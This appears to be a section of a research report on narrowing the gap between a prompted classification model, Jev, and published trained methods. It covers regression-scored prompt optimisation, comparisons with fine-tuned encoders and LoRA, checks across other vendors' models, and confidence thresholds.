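Someone with labelled examples can use them to improve Jev's questions instead of training a model. In *GEPA*, a well-known method, a language model reads about a prompt's failures and writes a better prompt. *GEPA* (2025) reports that this often improves results after only a few trials. Šuppa and Kopčan adapted the idea for models that return probabilities.

Their search uses 500 labelled training examples and a separate validation set, which it needs for choosing between candidates:

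1. A language model writes alternatives to the original question from the task definition alone. Jev answers all of them on 400 of the training examples.
2. For each question, a program fits a logistic regression, a small classifier that predicts the gold label from Jev's answers. It scores the question by how well this works on examples held out from the fitting.
3. The language model sees the four best questions and the eight worst mistakes and proposes 20 new variants. A variant can ask for eight similar labelled examples to accompany each text. Jev answers the new questions and the program scores them. This step runs four times.
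4. The program tries combinations of questions and sends the best to the validation set.
5. A new candidate has to gain at least one point there to be kept. The chosen one then gets a single run on the test set.

The regression in step 2 gives each label $y$ a score from Jev's answers $f_1, f_2, \dots$, using weights that it learns from the gold labels:

$$s_y = b_y + \sum_j w_{yj} f_j.$$

A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Take the customer who was charged twice and whose app crashes, at the company where staff send every crash to the engineers. Suppose the ordinary question gives billing 0.69, technical fault 0.25 and account access 0.06, and the search has added the question "Does the message mention a crash?", which Jev answers with 0.97. Suppose also that the regression has learned to multiply each label's own probability by 3, and to add 4 times the crash answer to the score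 for technical fault. The three scores are then 2.07, 4.63 and 0.18, and technical fault wins with a probability of 0.92. (All these numbers are invented.)

The labels have produced a small trained classifier that uses Jev's answers as its input, so the result is no longer zero-shot.

Fitting the regression before scoring a question matters a lot. Most prompt optimisers score a question by whether the model's top answer is right, but a question whose top answer is often wrong can still be useful if its probabilities separate the labels. On eight tasks, two standard versions of *GEPA* closed a median of 35% and 40% of the gap to the published methods, while Šuppa and Kopčan's search closed 72%. A version of *GEPA* that also used labelled examples and calibration closed 66%, and its difference from Šuppa and Kopčan's search could be due to chance.

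A typical search cost $1.66 and took 11 minutes, not counting the first set of questions or the work of developing the search. Running Jev with the original question cost about five cents per 1,000 texts.

### What 500 labels add

Šuppa and Kopčan gave the same labels to several remedies on 13 tasks. They measured the share of the gap that each one closed:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{Jev's score with a prompt alone}}{\text{published score} - \text{Jev's score with a prompt alone}}.$$

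On EZ-STANCE, for example, Jev scored 60.7, the published method 81.2 and the optimised questions 77.0 on average, which closes 80% of the gap. These are the medians over the 13 tasks:

| Remedy | Gap closed | Tasks on which it reached the published score | Typical cost of building it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration of the original question | 23% | 0 | $0.04 |
| Optimised questions with calibration or regression | 72% | 3 | $1.66 |
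| Fine-tuned encoder or similar small classifier | 59% | 3 | 0.37 GPU-hours |
| Qwen3.8-27B tuned with LoRA | 97% | 6 | 1.03 GPU-hours |

Averaged over the 12 tasks other than TB-Dense, the questions and the encoders were equivalent within 2 points. Fine-tuning failed on TB-Dense, where the encoder's score varied from 23 to 42 between runs. The difference between 72% and 59% therefore doesn't mean that the questions were more accurate. The interval for the 72% is also wide, from 41% to 97%.

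LoRA tuning scored higher than both the optimised questions and the encoders. Its average lead over the optimised questions was 3.7 points, with an interval from 2.6 to 5.1. Some of its advantage over the encoders surely comes from size, since the tuned model has 27 billion weights and the encoders have fewer than half a billion. The same Qwen model also answered Jev's optimised questions with its weights unchanged. The tuned version scored higher on all 13 tasks, by a median of 4.6 points, and size can't explain that difference. This comparison somewhat favours tuning, because the search had optimised the questions for Jev and not for Qwen.

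The individual scores vary more than the medians suggest. The optimised questions here come from a single run of the search:

| Task | Jev, prompt alone | Optimised questions | Encoder | LoRA | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance of a tweet (EZ-STANCE) | 60.7 | 77.7 | 69.8 | 79.5 | 81.2 |
| Type of indirect hatred | 41.9 | 60.4 | 56.2 | 63.5 | 60.0 |
| Stated or implied meaning (INLI) | 76.8 | 82.4 | 85.9 | 85.9 | 92.4 |
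| Order of two events (TB-Dense) | 54.3 | 62.4 | 30.8 | 68.9 | 68.6 |
| Content of a student essay | 22.5 | 61.9 | 69.7 | 68.6 | 63.1 |
| Hateful or offensive posts (HateXplain) | 55.6 | 64.6 | 64.4 | 70.0 | 64.0 |

A method can close the whole measured gap and still score below full training. On HateXplain, the gap was measured against a published method, also from Nghiem and colleagues, that used only 6% of the training labels and scored 64. Their models trained on all the labels scored 72. Jev's optimised questions closed more than 100% of the gap but still scored about 7 points below the fully trained models.

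With one exception, the remedies beat the published score only where Šuppa and Kopčan had rebuilt the test set or its inputs, so some of these wins could be due to an easier selection of texts.

They had also developed the search on eight of the 13 tasks, including the test data, and had chosen those eight because they showed large gaps that the researchers attributed to conventions. The other five tasks are a cleaner check because a fixed rule selected them after the search was final. On those five, the optimised questions also closed a median of 72% of the gap, ranging from 33% to 106% on individual tasks.

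Besides the 500 training labels, validation needed another 376 to 1,000, for a total of 876 to 1,500. All the remedies except simple calibration used both sets, so the comparison between them is fair, but someone with exactly 500 labels should expect smaller gains. Once the questions were fixed, fitting the regression on 100 labels closed 61% of the gap, compared with 75% for 400 labels in the same run. The regression needed more data when the questions contained no labelled examples. On the seven tasks of this kind, 100 labels closed only 10% of the gap and 400 closed 57%.

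### Three other vendors

To check whether a shortfall could come from a weakness particular to Jev, Šuppa and Kopčan sent the same requests to Cloudflare's Clef, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions and Microsoft-Decision-1, leaving out one expensive test set. Clef was in the same outcome group as Jev on 39 of 45 test sets, OpenAI's model on 41 and Microsoft's on 37. All three scored below the published method on all 17 convention test sets in the comparison.

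This makes an explanation peculiar to Jev unlikely. It is weaker evidence for conventions, because most of the gaps were large and any model with similar abilities would have fallen short. If label misalignment is the cause, different models should not only fall short but also make the same mistakes on the same texts. Rao and Callison-Burch checked this for grading by looking at how three prompted language models had judged the cases behind Jev's 84 most confident errors. The language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent.

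Human disagreement may explain some of this overlap. Of the 72 confident errors on texts with several raters, 62 were on texts where the raters had disagreed. When sensible readers dispute a label, several models could easily err in the same direction.

The optimised questions also helped the other vendors' models, although the search had used only Jev. Once the regression was refitted, Clef closed 77% of its own gap, Microsoft's model 74% and OpenAI's 43%. The questions were apparently suited to the tasks as well as to Jev.

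### Answering only when confident

A user can accept only Jev's confident answers, as the bank did when it passed uncertain messages to a human. Suppose Jev gets 77 of 100 texts right, including 56 of the 60 it is most confident about. Its accuracy on those 60 is 93%, about the same as that of a trained classifier that gets 92 of all 100 right.

Šuppa and Kopčan tested confidence thresholds on 13 test sets for which the papers report accuracy or the share of correct first choices. They used half of each test set to find the lowest threshold that would, with high probability, keep Jev's accuracy above the published figure, then checked it on the other half. When Jev had to answer everything, it fell short on 6 of the 13. When it could skip texts below the threshold, it reached the published figure on three of those six in most of the trials, while still answering between 41% and 87% of the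 texts. Those three were a set of scientific abstracts sorted by field, a set of factual questions, and INLI. No threshold worked on the three sets of attack techniques.

The comparison favours Jev because it sets Jev's accuracy on the texts that were easier for it against the published method's accuracy on all the texts. The trained classifier in the invented example would probably also do better than 92% on the easier 60. Choosing the threshold also requires labels, here for up to half the test set. Still, this is a realistic way to use a model if people are available to handle the remaining texts.

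Passing the uncertain texts to another language model helps much less. In Rao and Callison-Burch's grading tests, Jev's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones to some degree on six of seven sets of texts with graded scales, but not on the learners' essays. Sending its uncertain cases to a prompted language model gained at most 2.7 points over the best single system, even with the threshold chosen in hindsight. Jev was confident in many of its wrong answers, so those texts never reached the second model, which would usually have made the same errors.
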